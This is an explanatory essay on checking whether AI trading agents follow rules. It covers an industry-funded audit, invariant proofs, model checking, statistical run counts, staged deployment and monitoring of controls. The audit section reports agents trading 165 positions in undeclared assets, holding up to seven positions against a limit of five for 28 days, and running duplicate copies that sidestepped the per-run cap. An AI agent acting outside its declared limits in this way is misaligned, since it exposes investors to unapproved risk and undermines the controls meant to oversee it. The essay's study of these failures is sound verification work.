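*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, October 2026) is a rare audit of compliance. All four authors work at Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents and paid for the study. They examined 2,627 positions that four of the company's agents opened and closed between February and August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. Of these, 18% were real orders and the rest were simulated trades at live prices.

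Each position had a stop, a price at which to close it and limit the loss. An agent that bought at 100 dollars with a 1% stop should have sold at 99.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Losses stay within the declared stop | 97.5% of all losses by value |
| No wider stops after a loss | All four agents passed |
| At most five open positions per run | 23 of 24 runs |
| Only the 12 declared assets | 165 positions (6.3%) in other assets |

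The 97.5% figure is generous because, when a trade loses twice what its stop allows, half of that loss still counts as within the stop. However, only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the declared amount.

An ordinary program closed the positions, and the AI model chose only the asset, the direction, the stop and the target. The results on stops, which Naja and colleagues present as evidence of disciplined agents, therefore mainly show that the program worked. It didn't work from 13 to 25 August, because a configuration change had switched the stops off. The real orders all date from 21 July to 27 August, so the agents had no working stops on 13 of the 38 days when real money was at risk.

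The limit of five positions also failed once, when one agent held up to seven and stayed above the limit for 28 days. Software that refused a sixth position would have prevented this, so the check was either missing or broken. The limit also applied to each run separately. From May, the company ran two copies of each agent at once, so the two could hold ten positions between them without breaking the limit. Of the second copy's positions, 31% matched one that the first copy already held, in the same asset and direction.

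The 165 positions in undeclared assets also broke a stated rule. The researchers disclose these positions, but none of their five compliance tests covers them. The audit is still more credible than its funding suggests, because the researchers published the trade records so that others can repeat the calculations, and they reported failures that embarrass their employer.

Showing that agents always follow the rules does not prove that the rules keep a market safe. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents that followed a rule to sell after a 3% loss turned most shocks into crashes.

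### A proof for any number of agents

For some rules a designer can do better than an audit. Suppose a payment system holds every agent's balance, no balance starts below zero, and the system handles one payment at a time. It carries out a payment of $x > 0$ from agent $i$ to agent $j$ only if $x \le b_i$, where $b_i$ is agent $i$'s balance. Afterwards the two balances are

$$b_i - x \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b_j + x \ge 0,$$

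and all the others are unchanged. So if no balance was negative before the payment, none is negative after it. None was negative at the start, so none is negative after the first payment, or the second, or any later one.

This is a proof by induction. It shows that "no balance is negative" is an invariant, which means that it is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. The proof holds for any number of agents. It also covers agents that lie, collude or run on models that nobody has built yet, because it assumes nothing about how agents decide.

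The guarantee that no balance goes below zero still depends on the payment system. If the system checked two payments of 80 dollars against a balance of 100 at the same moment, it would approve both and leave the agent at minus 60. If it accepted negative amounts, an agent could "pay" a neighbour minus 50 dollars and so take 50 dollars from the neighbour, even if the neighbour's account was empty. Rent and taxes have to pass the same check. And as with a ban on borrowing, a shop that can't pay its rent is still bankrupt, even though its balance never goes below zero.

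A cap on leverage is harder to guarantee because other agents' trades can change a fund's leverage, whereas they can't reduce its bank balance without its consent. Software can refuse any purchase that would take a fund's leverage above 5, but a 5% fall in price can still push it from 5 to above 6, as in the earlier margin call.

No such proof exists for "prices do not collapse", because the price depends on everybody's orders. Suppose each sale lowers the price by 0.5%, and each of 100 agents may sell one unit an hour. If all the agents sell in the same hour, the price falls by 39%. A designer can't prove by induction that the price stays above 80 dollars, because one permitted sale can take it from 80.10 to 79.70. If the venue forbade trades below 80, it could prove that none takes place, but not that anybody will buy at 80, so sellers might be unable to sell at all.

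### Checking every state

When no simple invariant is available, a computer can examine every state the agents could reach, a method called model checking. A state describes the whole economy at one moment, including each shop's cash and price. The program begins at the starting state, follows every permitted step and looks for a path to a forbidden state. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave an early method in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*. Its running time grows in proportion to the total number of states and steps between them.

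That map quickly becomes enormous as shops are added. If a shop can have ten levels of cash and five prices, it has 50 possible states. Five shops then have $50^5$, or about 312 million, combined states, which a computer that checks a billion a second can get through in a third of a second. Ten shops have about $10^{17}$, which would take the same computer about three years. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) notes that this exponential growth often makes the method impractical for more than a few agents.

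If the shops are interchangeable, the program can just count how many are in each state. Ten shops then have 63 billion combinations, which take about a minute to check, but a hundred shops still have around $10^{40}$.

Settling the question for every population size would be better, but Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can do this for every system of simple agents. This is because a large enough group of simple agents can work as a computer, with each agent storing one symbol of its memory. Deciding whether any population ever reaches a forbidden state would then mean deciding whether a program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs. Proofs for particular systems are still possible, as the one about balances shows.

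### When a small population settles the question

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists several ways to handle systems of any size. One is to find a cutoff, a population size $c$ such that

$$\text{the property holds for } n \text{ agents} \iff \text{it holds for } c \text{ agents}, \qquad \text{for all } n \ge c.$$

*Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes a case that Emerson and Namjoshi studied, in which processes form a ring and pass a token around it. For properties that concern each process separately, the cutoff is 2, which means that if such a property holds in a ring of two processes, it also holds in any larger ring. A program therefore only has to check the ring of two.

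Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a technique for finding cutoffs in one class of multi-agent systems, applied it to a robotics example, and added it to MCMAS, an open-source model checker. An arbitrary number of agents can even be easier to handle than a fixed number. For example, *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) cites a problem about shared-memory programs that is, as far as computer scientists know, harder for a fixed number of programs than for an arbitrary number.

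A cutoff would replace the scaling test with a proof. If the cutoff were 200, a rule that holds for 200 agents would be certain to hold for 2,000. Markets are poor candidates for a cutoff because a trader responds to a price that everybody's orders have moved, whereas a process in the ring can respond to the rest of the system only through the token. Also, nobody can write down a short list of the states an LLM agent can be in.

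### Finding a rule in the first place

Finding a good rule can be as hard as checking one. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied "social laws", rules fixed in advance by a designer that forbid certain actions in certain situations, and applied them to mobile robots. A law for robots has to prevent collisions and still let every robot reach its destination, much as a market rule has to prevent crashes and still allow a minimum of trade.

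The general problem of finding a suitable law is NP-complete, so no known method finds one quickly in every case. A designer who must allow or forbid each of 20 combinations of situation and action has about a million possible laws to choose from, and with 200 combinations there are about $10^{60}$.

This is a worst case, since somebody who understands the market doesn't search blindly. A designer who tries many rules can also be fooled by luck. If 20 useless rules each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A rule that passes needs a second test with new random seeds.

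### How many runs are enough

Statistical model checking gives up certainty to avoid examining every state. A program runs the simulation many times with different seeds and checks in each run whether a property holds, such as "the price never falls by more than 30% within a year". It then estimates the probability that the property holds, with a margin of error. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of runs depends on the precision required, not on the number of states.

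Karten, Crow and Jin ran each setting of their price war three times. How much would three runs without a crash prove? If the true probability of a crash is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For three runs, that is 63%.

| Runs, all without a crash | Highest plausible crash probability |
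|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Measuring a probability usually takes more runs than showing that it is small. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is sufficient whatever the true probability. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs with a crash, then

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This requires

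$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}445.$$

The inequality is conservative. If the true probability is about 1%, a few hundred runs give a similar margin, but an estimate of 1% plus or minus one percentage point is too imprecise to be much use.

This many runs is practical with simple programs but takes a lot of computation with language models. Regmi and colleagues used 21.5 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, for the 91 runs of their town economy, or about 236 million per run. At this rate, 18,445 runs would take about 4.4 trillion tokens, some 200 times as many as their whole study. The 299 clean runs that rule out a crash probability above 1% would take about 71 billion.

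### Letting a program choose the number of runs

MultiVeStA is a statistical model checker that works with existing simulations. The simulation only has to accept three commands: restart with a new seed, advance one step, and return the value of some quantity. MultiVeStA adds runs until the confidence interval is as narrow as the user requested. Halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

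In *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021), Vandin, Giachini and colleagues used automated statistical analysis to correct an earlier study of a prediction market. The earlier researchers had misjudged how long the market took to settle down, so they got the number of agents that survive in the long run wrong. Vandin and colleagues could tell because Daniele Giachini had already derived the correct answer mathematically with Giulio Bottazzi. For a larger economic model, running simulations in parallel on 20 processor cores cut the analysis from 15 days to about 16 hours.

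In *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) applied MultiVeStA to a simulated national economy with firms, banks and a government. They varied 12 settings one at a time and tracked average unemployment, growth and one firm's market share. MultiVeStA needed between 1,450 and 14,000 runs on average to reach the chosen precision, depending on the setting and the quantity measured, whereas researchers often use only 50 or 100. Tighter credit requirements clearly raised unemployment and reduced growth, while changes to how firms switch between forecasting methods made almost no difference.

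The study measured averages, which can hide a crash. If unemployment is 4.7% in 199 of 200 runs and 50% in the other, the average is 4.9%. The study measured unemployment to within half a percentage point, so it could not reliably distinguish this economy from one that never crashes. A designer should instead use MultiVeStA to estimate the share of runs in which unemployment ever passes a threshold such as 20%. Changing one setting at a time can also miss a tipping point that depends on two settings together.

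In the Island Model, 20 agents choose between using technologies they know and searching a grid for better ones. When Blando and colleagues varied the returns to scale, 30 to 60 runs were enough, partly because they needed little precision. They allowed the confidence interval for the logarithm of output to be up to 1 wide, which is a factor of 2.7 in output.

Even that could not be achieved when agents carried more of their skills over to new technologies. Results were steady enough only when this setting was 0 or 0.1, and the model's default is 0.5. Early luck can lead this economy to either growth or stagnation, so the average across runs may not resemble any single run. If MultiVeStA keeps requiring more runs, the designer should look at the individual runs before buying more computing time.

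### One LLM agent among 320

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model adds to the resources a simulation needs. They used Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. One of about 320 agents used a language model to count its neighbours from the same group, and the others used the ordinary rule.

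MultiVeStA needed 20 runs for each version. Those runs took about 2 seconds without the LLM and 8,917 seconds, or two and a half hours, with it. At those speeds, 18,445 runs would take half an hour without the LLM and 95 days with it.

The LLM agent made no detectable difference to the share of agents that were content where they lived. A detectable difference was very unlikely, because one agent's contentment changes that share by only about 0.3 percentage points and the researchers allowed a confidence interval up to 10 points wide.

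Before these runs, they tested whether four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model could do the counting. The two smallest made mistakes or got stuck, while the two larger ones passed all 24 trials. Any test of compliance should begin this way, because an agent can't follow a rule it can't apply. But even if the trials are independent, 24 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 12%. The LLM agent made 61 decisions in each run, so an error rate of 1% would produce at least one mistake in 46% of runs.

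### Rare crashes, adapting opponents and new models

The rarer a crash is, the more runs it takes to measure its probability. Estimating the probability to within 50% of its true value takes about 1,500 runs if it is 1%, and about 150,000 if it is 0.01%. A designer can reduce the number of runs by starting some of them in a dangerous state. Suppose that most funds reach their borrowing caps in one year out of 100, and that one in 100 of those years ends in a crash. The overall probability of a crash is 1 in 10,000, but a few thousand runs are enough to estimate each of the two 1-in-100 probabilities. This works only if the designer already knows which states are dangerous.

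Opponents who adapt are a more serious problem, because the calculations assume that the real market follows the same probabilities as the test runs. Suppose a trader could use 1,000 different strategies against a rule, and exactly one of them always causes a crash. Tests that pick strategies at random will show a crash rate of 0.1%, and the rule will pass. But a trader who profits from crashes will search for that strategy, and the crash rate can then rise to 100%. Naja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether other traders could learn to exploit their agents.

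Designers can pay people or train programs to look for such strategies. A failed search is some evidence of safety, but it has no margin of error because nobody knows how much better the next attacker will be. The proof about balances does not have this weakness because it covers every payment that any agent could request.

A new model also invalidates old test results. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model in their town, every outcome they measured changed. A model's host may update it without the owner doing anything, so a marketplace should record the model version with each test and repeat the test when the version changes. The marketplace also needs to repeat a balance check after any change to the payment software, but not for a new model.

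### Monitoring and staged deployment

Since testing can't cover everything, a designer can introduce agents gradually. In the town, ten shops might first let their agents suggest prices that a person approves. The agents could then set prices themselves with 100 dollars each, and later with more money and in more shops. Naja and colleagues similarly advise investors to see an agent's complete trading record before they begin with a small, controlled test.

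A small start limits the losses from anything the simulation left out. It also shows how the agents' own orders affect prices, which trades simulated at live prices can't show. But some failures appear only when many agents take part, as when thousands of small accounts sell at once. So before each expansion, the designer should write down what the simulation predicts, such as how much prices will vary and how many shops will fail. If the results fall well outside the prediction, the expansion should stop until somebody can explain why.

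A long period without trouble doesn't prove that the risk of a crash is low. Suppose a market runs for a year without a crash, and each day carries the same independent risk. By the calculation used for clean runs, the highest plausible daily risk is about 0.8%. At that risk, the chance of a crash during a second year would be 95%.

A venue learns more by monitoring the conditions that lead to crashes than by waiting for a crash. It can measure how much its agents have borrowed, how many run on the same model, how similar their orders are and how many days of costs their cash would cover. These figures change daily, so the venue learns something from them even in a year without a crash. It should decide in advance what levels will trigger a response, because everyone has a reason to delay when the market is rising.

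The controls need monitoring too. Hygentra's stops were off for 13 days, and its position limit failed for 28. Every morning, a venue could send its own software an order that the rules forbid, and suspend trading by agents if the order goes through.
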